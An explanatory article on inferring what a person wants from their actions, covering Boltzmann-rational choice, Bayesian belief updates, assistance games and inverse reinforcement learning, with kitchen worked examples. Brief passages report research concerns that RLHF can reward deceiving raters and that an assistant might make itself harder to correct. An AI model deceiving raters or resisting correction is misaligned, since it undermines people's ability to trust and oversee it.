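# Learning What a Person Wants from Physical Actions as Well as Questions and Answers

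## What it means to learn preferences from actions

Learning preferences from actions means inferring what a person wants by watching what they do. Researchers study this problem in artificial intelligence, robotics and economics. It arises whenever a machine has to help someone who hasn't said exactly what they want.

Suppose a person comes into a kitchen to make a hot drink, and an assistant is there to help but does not know whether the person wants tea or coffee. The assistant can ask, which settles the matter but interrupts the person. It can also watch. If the person reaches for the tea tin, the assistant has good reason to set out a teapot. This evidence takes no extra effort from the person, who was going to reach for a tin anyway, but it is weaker than an answer because people do pick up the wrong tin. The assistant also can't choose when the evidence arrives, and by the time the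 person's hand is on the tin, part of the work it could have done is over.

Real systems face much the same choice. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) describes an adult with motor impairments who steers an assistive robot arm to eat dinner. If the robot recognises that the person wants the fork, it can move towards the fork itself, so the person needs fewer and less precise inputs. This would help the person more than a question before every mouthful.

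### Physical and communicative actions

A physical action changes the state of the task, and may also reveal information. Taking a tea tin off the shelf and deleting a sentence from a shared document are both physical actions, because "physical" here refers to changing the task, not to bodily movement. A communicative action, such as saying "tea", changes only what the other party believes.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives the distinction a formal version for assistance games, in which person and assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. Such a game is communicative when the person's choice of action does not affect the transitions, meaning the way one state of the world leads to the next. If s is the present state and s′ the next one, then

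p(s′ | s, person's action, assistant's action) = p(s′ | s, assistant's action)

whatever the person does.

Everyday behaviour mixes physical and communicative actions. Pointing at the tea tin is communicative because it doesn't move the tin. Holding the tin up for the assistant to see both moves it and sends a message. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the action would have changed if nobody had been looking. The tin would still be on the counter after a reach, but pointing would have changed nothing in the kitchen. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* observes that people use many such behaviours when they explain a task to each other, and adjust them as they see what the learner does. The paper's method removes the separate channel for messages. Two artificial agents train together, only one of them knows the task, and both can act only in the physical environment. The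 hypothesis is that informative behaviour will still emerge.

One formalism can cover both kinds of action. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot and even switching it off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, based on a reward function. The assistant then needs a model of how a person's wants lead to their choices.

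### States, rewards and values

Work on learning preferences from actions usually starts with the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces through both economics and machine learning. A state s describes everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the tins are and whether the water is hot. An action a leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

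A reward function r(s, a; θ) scores states s and actions a by how well they serve the person. The parameters θ specify the person's reward function. In the kitchen example, θ has two possible values, tea and coffee.

Reward is immediate, but people reach for a tin for the sake of a drink that comes later. The value of an action, written Q, therefore adds up what the action brings now and what it makes possible:

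Q(s, a; θ) = r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′; θ)

The sum runs over the possible next states. V(s′; θ) is the highest Q available in the next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Suppose that the right drink gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 1, and γ is 1 because the task is short. Taking the right tin, spooning out the contents and pouring the water takes three steps, for a value of 7. Someone who takes the wrong tin first must also put it back, which makes five steps and a value of 5. Only the gap of 2 will matter, so we can give the right tin a value of 2 and the wrong one a value of 0.

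### From a reach to a belief

The assistant's belief b(θ) is its probability distribution over θ. Here it begins at 0.5 for each drink. To revise it, the assistant needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given preferences chooses. The most common one takes the person to be Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

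The denominator sums over all the actions a′ available to the person. When β = 0, the person picks at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best action. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax.

Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into a new belief. It multiplies the old belief in each θ by the probability of the action under that θ, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

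b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

Let β be 1. If the person wants tea, the tea tin is worth 2 and the coffee tin 0, so the person reaches for the tea tin with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.881. If the person wants coffee, the values swap and the same reach has probability 0.119. After seeing it, the assistant's belief in tea is

(0.881 × 0.5) / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.881

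The belief equals the likelihood only because the assistant started with a belief of 0.5. Now the person picks up a tea strainer and leaves the coffee filter, again choosing a value of 2 over a value of 0. Belief in tea rises to 0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982. Each such action multiplies the odds on tea by 7.389. A single spoken answer that is right 99 times in 100 would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.99, which is as much evidence as two to three of these actions provide.

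Suppose the person can also fetch the kettle, which has a value of 2 whether they want tea or coffee, since both drinks need hot water. A person who wants tea fetches it with probability 7.389 / (7.389 + 7.389 + 1) = 0.468, and so does a person who wants coffee. The two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the assistant's belief doesn't change. An action teaches the assistant something only if people with different preferences would take it with different probabilities. If the assistant had also thought the person might want cold juice, seeing them fetch the kettle would have made juice less likely but left the relative odds of tea and coffee unchanged. So when a person always fills the kettle first, an assistant that only watches learns nothing during that time about whether they want tea or coffee, though it could have found out by asking.

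Much depends on β. With β at 0.5 the first reach lifts the belief only to 0.731, and with β at 3 it lifts it to 0.998. The formula contains only the product of β and Q, so a careful person with mild preferences looks just like a careless person with strong ones. Taking logarithms shows what behaviour can reveal at best:

log P(a | s, θ) − log P(a′ | s, θ) = β (Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a′; θ))

Even if we knew exactly how often the person takes each action, we could infer only the differences in value between actions, not the values themselves. This point is central to Rawat and Rust's survey.

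They also show that the formula can describe choices made without mistakes. Suppose the person always takes the action with the highest total of Q and some extra value that the observer cannot see. If these extra values are independent across actions and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then to the observer the person's choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, with β equal to one over the curve's scale. A tea drinker who picks up the coffee tin may have grabbed it by mistake, or may be moving it to reach the tea behind. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant would offer the tea in the first and keep out of the way in the second.

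The belief also depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the assistant's software lists "tea tin, left hand" and "tea tin, right hand" as two actions but the coffee tin as only one. With the same values as before, a reach for the tea tin raises the belief only to 0.815, though nothing about the person has changed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) avoids this problem by treating actions that lead to equivalent changes of state as one action.

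A belief is useful to the assistant only if it guides its next action. The standard model for choosing that action is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. In the kitchen, the full state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and the person's actions but never θ, so its policy π(a | s, b) uses the belief b in place of θ. Suppose setting out the teapot earns a reward of 1 if the person wants tea and −2 if the person wants coffee. If the assistant's belief that the person wants tea is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the assistant does better to wait. At a belief of 0.881, the expected reward is 0.643. A full POMDP solution would also account for what the assistant could learn by waiting.

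*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that the likelihood comes from the person's whole policy, not from the single action observed. Reaching for the tea tin suggests that someone wants tea if they would have reached for the coffee had they wanted coffee, but it is no evidence of a preference if they always take down both tins.

### Where the idea comes from

An early version of this idea comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without first assuming some inner quantity of satisfaction. A shopper who chooses one basket of goods over another that costs no more reveals a preference for the first. Ten years later Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that there is a consistent pattern to reveal. The assistant in the kitchen also depends on the person's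 actions following a consistent pattern.

Control engineers usually begin with a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system behaves, and derive the control law that optimizes it. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) addresses the inverse problem of finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy and a performance index serves as a reward function, so this is the kitchen problem without the noise. Kalman solved it completely, but only for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic losses and a single control variable.

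A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the idea to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They asked which criteria a human operator is optimising, if the operator is performing optimally. They asked this partly because engineers could not write down what good performance was, and so tried one performance index after another until the result looked right. The data were inconclusive, although some trends fitted the hypothesis that operators optimise. Obermayer and Muckler also warned that if the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system can be made to count as optimal, even an unstable one.

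Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) provided methods for doing this. Some of the early interest was scientific, with examples including bee foraging and birdsong (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). The other aim was to build machines that learn a task from somebody who can already do it. A reward function is more useful for this than a copy of the behaviour because it can still apply when the situation changes. If somebody swaps the tins, an assistant that has only learned to hand over the left-hand tin will fail, but one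 that has learned that the person wants tea will still hand over the tea.

Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the problem Obermayer and Muckler had warned about, that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested, as a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Rawat and Rust show how large the set is. For any function h of the state, adding γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. But in a new environment with different transition probabilities, the altered reward can predict different behaviour from the original. The kitchen example avoids this problem only because the assistant started with two candidate reward functions, both fully written out.

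Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir combined the Boltzmann formula with Bayes' rule in 2007, which gives the update worked through above. Economists already had the formula from Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and John Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same kind of inference, which they called inverse planning, to model how people understand one another's actions.

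In nearly all of this work, the observer watches without taking part. In Samuelson's account, for example, the observer does not interfere with what the shopper buys. But an assistant in a kitchen moves the same tins as the person, who can see it doing so.

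## Setting up the problem with the person inside it

A developer building an assistant has to decide where the person belongs in the model. The person can stand outside the task and give feedback on it, or act in the same environment as the assistant and change what happens there.

Developers of chatbots have mostly made the first choice. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, developers fit a reward function to the judgements, and further training pushes the model towards responses that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that people can be fooled into rating an unhelpful response highly, so training can reward deception. They add that training a model to produce highly rated single responses does little to encourage it to ask what the user meant. They also criticise code autocomplete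 tools for predicting the user's next action instead of complementing it. An assistant built that way in our kitchen would reach for the tea tin at the same moment as the person, when fetching the teapot would be more useful.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar gap. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. They instead give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. Learning about the person's preferences helps the robot pursue that objective but never replaces it.

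### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote this down as a game for two players with identical payoffs. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states, such as every arrangement of tins, kettle and teapot.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the person and to the assistant. The two sets can differ.
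- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the person does a_H and the assistant does a_R.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, here tea and coffee.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, which both players share.
- P₀(s, θ) is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know this prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, collect the same reward and see what the other did. Then T produces the next state. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the big difference between the players is the information each one has.

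The assistant receives the reward but cannot observe it, since its policy takes in only states and actions. If it could observe the reward, it could work out θ by trial and error, without any evidence from the person. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is part of the problem's definition.

An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP, places the person in the environment differently. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a Markov decision process in which the assistant can see everything except the person's goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person and the assistant take turns, and either may do nothing on a turn. Most parts of this model match parts of the assistance game, but it has one extra part, the person's policy π. This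 policy gives the probability of each of the person's actions for every state and goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one.

When π is part of the model, the person is part of the environment, just as the kettle is. The assistant can predict the person's next action with some uncertainty, but the person doesn't consider the assistant when choosing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person as a second decision-maker, who may give up some reward now to show the assistant something useful. A later section covers how an assistant should interpret such behaviour.

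The parameters θ can describe much more than a choice between two drinks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant they could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. In their Minecraft experiments, θ is a complete plan of a house, and each block that a player correctly places or removes earns a reward of 1. The standard definition keeps θ fixed throughout the game, which suits a single short task better than a long period in which preferences may change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the state, has the two players repeat a one-step game for many rounds, and lets the preference change from one round to the next.

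### From a game to a POMDP

A game with two players is harder to solve than a decision problem with one. But if we fix the person's policy, only the assistant still has decisions to make, so the game becomes a POMDP.

Let π_H(a_H | s, θ) be the probability that a person with preferences θ takes action a_H in state s. As before, the full state is the pair (s, θ) with θ hidden, and θ never changes. If the assistant takes action a_R, the probability that the person does a_H and the world moves to s′ is

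P(a_H, s′ | s, θ, a_R) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

The assistant's expected reward for that step averages over what the person might do:

R̄(s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

These two formulas supply everything a POMDP needs: a state with a hidden part, transitions, rewards, and observations in the form of a_H and s′. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit it to Rohin Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues describe the same structure as a collection of ordinary decision problems that share their states, with one problem for each goal, where the assistant cannot see which problem it is in.

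The observations then change the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) b(θ) / Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ′) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) b(θ′)

T doesn't depend on θ, so it has the same value in every term and cancels. This leaves the update from the previous section, with π_H as the human model. Once the assistant has seen the person take the tea tin, it learns nothing more about θ from the gap on the shelf. Fern and colleagues do allow transitions to depend on the goal, partly so that they can treat a simple message from the person as a change in the state. In that case, T stays in the formula and the new state is also evidence about θ.

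To make each decision, the assistant needs only the current state s and its belief about θ, not the full history. Future rewards and observations depend on the past only through s and θ, and the belief contains everything the past reveals about θ. Suppose one person takes the tea tin and then the strainer, and another takes the strainer first. Both kitchens end up in the same state, and with the earlier numbers the assistant's belief in tea is 0.982 in both cases. Any plan has the same expected reward in both kitchens, so the assistant can ignore the order. This argument requires the person's policy to depend only on s and θ. If people grow more careful after the assistant makes a mistake, the state must include a record of the mistake.

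The best achievable value from state s with belief b is therefore

V(s, b) = max over a_R of Σ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ) [R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(s′, b′)]

where the outer sum runs over θ and a_H and the inner one over s′. The updated belief b′ appears inside the value of the current action, so the assistant plans with the knowledge that it will learn more. Recall that setting out the teapot earned 1 if the person wanted tea and −2 if they wanted coffee, so at a belief of 0.5 the assistant did better to do nothing and earn 0. Now let the assistant wait one step, watch which tin the person takes, and set out the teapot only after a reach for the tea. That reach has probability 0.5, and after it the teapot has an expected reward of 0.643, so with no discounting the plan is worth 0.32. A calculation that held the belief at 0.5 would miss this.

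Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result for when the person's policy is not fixed. They look for the best pair of policies that the two players could agree on before the person learns θ. This is extremely hard for cooperative games in general, because each player may hold a long private history that the other has to reason about. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see can solve the whole problem as one POMDP, whose hidden states are again pairs of s and θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief.

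The coordinator's own choices are more complicated, however, because it can't see θ and so has to give the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. With five actions and two drinks there are 25 such rules, but with twenty drinks there are about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise a practical objection, which is that nobody can program the person to follow their half of an agreed plan. The optimal pair shows how well the two could do together, but an assistant for real people needs a model of what those people will do.

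Even with a fixed person, the problem can be too hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can achieve a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even if every action has only one possible outcome, because the person's choices can still be random. But the person in their proof reveals practically nothing about the goal until the end of the task. Fern and colleagues regard such cases as pathological compared with those real assistants are likely to meet.

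### Reward learning as a restricted game

In the more common design, called reward learning, one module estimates the reward function and another acts on the estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, formally defines both reward learning and assistance, and shows that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions.

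The first restriction makes the game communicative, as defined earlier. The second divides the game into a phase in which the person and the assistant communicate, followed by one in which the assistant acts without receiving further information.

The restrictions make the second phase simple. No new evidence can arrive, so the belief stays the same, and the assistant can replace the unknown reward function with its average:

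R̄(s, a_R) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a_R; θ)

The best policy for this average reward is also the best policy under uncertainty, and finding it means solving an ordinary MDP. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person can make two items in any combination, and so does slightly more than communicate. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, which have expected rewards of 75, 15 and 50, so it makes 90 staples. If the person had made one of each, the average would have been 1/2 and the robot would have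 done best with 50 of each.

The equivalence holds only if the first module passes on its whole belief, but many systems pass on only a single best guess. Shah also counts inverse reinforcement learning as reward learning, because the person demonstrates the task in one episode and the robot performs it in another.

Shah separates the comparison between reward learning and assistance from the question of how to train a system. Both terms describe how a system behaves once it is running, and developers could use human feedback to train either kind. Laidlaw and colleagues' complaint that RLHF discourages questions is therefore best read as a complaint about rating single responses, which is only one way to use feedback.

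### What changes without the restrictions

If we drop the division into phases, the assistant can start work before it knows everything and plan around answers it expects to get later. Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies use the same crust. So it makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie.

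Suppose the right pie is worth 9 and the wrong one 0, the crust takes an hour and the rest another hour, and each hour Alice waits at home reduces the value by 2. If the robot guesses the filling and bakes the pie before Alice arrives, it has a one in three chance of being right, for an expected value of 3. If it does nothing until Alice has answered, the pie is right but two hours late, for a value of 5. If it makes the crust before she arrives and then asks about the filling, the pie is right and only one hour late, for a value of 7. A two-phase design can't produce this last plan because the robot asks its question in the middle of the work.

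People often suggested alternating between the modules, say with ten steps of learning and then ten of control, so Shah and colleagues included the idea in their paper and showed that it falls short. The two modules still don't share information. The control module treats the current estimate as final, so nothing leads it to stop at the crust and leave the filling until Alice can answer.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* works out what an assistant should do while it waits for an answer. The person in this model does nothing until some random moment and then reveals the entire reward function. If this happens with a fixed probability p at every step, the best policy before that moment is the one that maximises

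R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here E is an average over the possible reward functions, and V*(s) is the most the assistant could earn from state s if it knew the true one. The first term favours states that are good on average, and the second favours states from which the assistant could serve many different wishes. A restaurant that prepares ingredients before its first customer has ordered is doing the same thing. The paper also warns that keeping options open is not always harmless, since an assistant might protect its own options by making itself harder to correct.

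The integrated design also changes which questions are worth asking. Both designs can ask questions, but a module that only learns the reward function can't tell which parts of it will matter. Shah imagines a household robot that first asks what time its owner likes dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, and eventually where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The robot would learn something about the owner's preferences from every answer. But it can't see that the last question is pointless without predicting which situations it will face, and in the two-module design only the control module makes such predictions.

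The kitchen example shows the same difference. Suppose the assistant is unsure whether the person wants tea or coffee, and equally unsure whether they take sugar, but there is no sugar in the house. Asking about the drink and asking about sugar would remove the same amount of uncertainty. But if the assistant has to decide about the teapot now, an answer about the drink raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.5, and an answer about sugar adds nothing. Whether the drink question is worth the interruption also depends on what the assistant could learn by watching, which a later section covers. A developer could help a separate learning module by giving it a list of relevant situations, but that list would be a forecast of what the assistant is going to do, so the module would no longer be separate from the one that chooses actions.

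In both the pie and the sugar examples, the person still only talks. If we also drop the requirement that the game be communicative, the person can work on the task, and the assistant can learn from that work while there is still time to help. In another of Shah's examples, a robot starts by putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is obviously useful. Meanwhile, the person starts to collect ingredients for a pie, and the robot notices and fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner would have to watch somebody make a whole cake before it could help with the next one.

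That delay matters most when people want different things on different days. In a hidden-goal MDP, each episode starts with a new, randomly drawn goal. A system that finishes learning before the episode begins can learn how often the person wants tea, but not whether they want it this morning. A system that keeps learning during the episode can get that information from seeing the person reach for the tin.

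| | Reward learning | Communicative assistance | Full assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Gives information before the assistant acts | Gives information at any time | Gives information and works on the task |
| What the assistant can plan around | Its belief at the end of the first phase | Answers it may get later | Later answers and later physical actions |
| In the kitchen | Asks about the drink, then makes it | Fills the kettle, asks, then makes the drink | Fills the kettle, sees the reach for the tea tin, sets out the teapot |

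### Reasons to keep learning and acting separate

Shah and colleagues compare designs that are optimal in theory. They don't show how to build the better one, and they acknowledge that it is hard to compute. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and update all of them as it watches, which quickly becomes infeasible. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier experiments mostly involved about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds. Their Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and a later section describes how they trained an assistant for it. Reward learning avoids much of this difficulty because, once the first phase is over, the assistant faces an ordinary MDP, for which efficient methods exist.

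The separate design is also easier to inspect. Its first module produces a reward function that developers can examine before anything acts on it. They can check how it ranks cases they understand, correct it, and reuse it with a better planner. But if an integrated assistant is a single neural network that turns histories into actions, its belief about the person may exist only as a pattern in the network's internal activity. An integrated assistant that computes b(θ) explicitly is much easier to check, but this computation is practical only when the set of possible preferences is small or has a convenient structure.

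The need for a human model is probably the most serious drawback. Both designs need some account of how preferences lead to evidence, such as how often people answer a question correctly. In an assistance game, the assistant must also predict how the person will respond to its actions. If it sets out a teapot, for example, it must predict whether a coffee drinker will put the teapot away, ignore it, or politely drink tea. A reward learner doesn't need this prediction, but an integrated assistant plans around it, so a mistake in its human model affects both what it learns and what it does.

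This weakens one of the main arguments for assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that these games remove the assistant's incentive to deceive, because its payoff depends on the person's true reward and not on the person's approval. This is mathematically correct, but a real assistant can maximise only the reward it expects based on its human model. If that model implies that the polite tea drinker likes the tea, the assistant will keep making it and count each cup as a success.

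Developers can build an assistant from separate modules that share information, a middle option between two sealed modules and one that does everything. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning algorithm that had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward signal, and the resulting assistants gave almost no help. Their more successful method predicts the person's actions and the rewards in one part of the system and plans in another, and the planner can use the predictions to look ahead. The pie-baking robot could also have separate parts, as long as its planner can take into account that Alice will be home later and able to answer a question.

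## Reading demonstrations and everyday behaviour

Whatever its design, an assistant needs a rule that turns what a person does into evidence about θ. The Boltzmann formula does this for a single action, such as reaching for a tin. But people also show a robot a whole task, push its arm away, switch it off or tell it what to do. In these cases, it is less obvious which options the person was choosing between.

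### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon and colleagues give a recipe that covers all of them. First, list the options the person chose from, a set C. Then say what each option c leads to, using a grounding function ψ that maps the option to a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions. The probability that the person picks c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′); θ))

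Here R is the total reward along the trajectory, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, R is their average total reward. As before, Bayes' rule multiplies b(θ) by this probability and rescales the result.

The grounding step is needed because a reward function scores what happens in the world, and a sentence or button press has no reward of its own. The instruction "avoid the rug" is grounded to all the routes that stay off the rug, each with equal probability, so the assistant can compare it with other instructions the person might have given. Grounding allows the same formula to handle both words and physical actions.

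| Behaviour | Options the person chose from | What an option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Shut-off | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| State left behind | Every state the surroundings could be in | The past behaviour that would have ended in that state |

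The next two sections cover the last three rows. In all four rows, the evidence depends on the options the person turned down as well as the one they took. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot can reach a goal by crossing a rug or going round it. If the person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that they want to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same route is a choice among all possible routes, including those that never reach the goal, so it also shows that the person wants to reach it. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

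But nobody shows the assistant all the options the person had, so it can get them wrong. In our kitchen, when the person reached for the tea tin, the assistant's belief that they wanted tea rose from 0.5 to 0.881 because they could have taken the coffee. If the coffee had run out and the person would have made tea whichever drink they preferred, the same reach should leave the belief at 0.5. Jeon and colleagues call the risk of getting the options wrong a major concern for reward learning.

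They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone demonstrates a task when they could have described it, the assistant can apply the same formula to that choice.

### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

A person giving a demonstration could have produced far more trajectories than a computer can list. Three methods from the 2000s deal with this in different ways.

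Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem of driving. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give to following distance, speed, choice of lane and everything else. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w the unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

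μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). So if two policies have the same feature expectations, they are equally good whatever the weights are, and a learner can do as well as the person without knowing what the person wants. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the person's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
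3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that their method always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Some mixture of the collected policies then earns within ε of what the person earns under their true reward function. To test the method, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and the learned drivers reproduced every style. Abbeel and Ng couldn't score these results against a true reward because nobody had written one down. In a grid world with known rewards, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

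The method returns policies, and the weights it finds may differ from the person's. The guarantee also depends on having the right features. For example, a person might drink tea on five mornings a week and coffee on two, depending on the weather, while the only features are "tea made" and "coffee made". An assistant that flips a weighted coin each morning would match both averages exactly but make the right drink only 59% of the time. It would need a feature such as "tea made on a cold morning" to do better. The learned policy also takes over the person's role, which suits a self-driving car, but an assistant that works beside the person needs the person's reward function.

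*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the uncertainty about the reward. It is the source of the kitchen update, but it applies the update to a reward function with a separate unknown number for every state. It assumes that the person is trying to maximise total reward and isn't exploring, and that their policy stays the same over time. Someone in an unfamiliar kitchen who opens every cupboard breaks both assumptions. Developers can use the prior to include what they know about the task. For example, if most states probably don't matter, the prior can favour rewards near zero.

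With so many unknowns, the assistant can't compute the belief for every reward function, so it draws samples. The paper's algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change to it. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new reward function explains the demonstrations, then repeats. Over many steps, it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. Working out the best behaviour for each proposed reward function is the slow part, so PolicyWalk keeps the previous best policy and revises it only when the change makes it suboptimal. A later sampler, ValueWalk, explores the values of actions instead of the rewards, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it performs better on imitation tasks.

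Ramachandran and Amir's method outputs a full belief over reward functions, which an assistant can use directly as b(θ). They also prove the rule behind the paperclip example, that an assistant should act on the average reward function if it will get no more evidence. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, even though the simulated experts behaved imperfectly.

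Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to matching features. They object that many different policies can match the same feature counts and that Abbeel and Ng give no way to choose between them. Their answer is to choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the counts and has no other preferences, which is the one with maximum entropy. If every action has a definite outcome, the probability of a path ζ is

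P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path, θ holds the weights and Z(θ) sums the numerator over all paths. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with every path as an option and β set to 1. Learning adjusts θ in the direction of the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. The method returns one set of weights and a probability for every path, and no belief about how far the weights themselves might be off.

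The maximum-entropy model and the action-based model can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. In one example, three such routes lead from A to B. Two roads leave A, and one of them forks further on. A driver who follows the Boltzmann formula at each junction takes each road half the time, so the route without a fork has probability 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has probability 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues criticise the action-based model because routes with equal reward can get different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most likely one. But a driver who really does decide one junction at a time might behave as the action-based model predicts.

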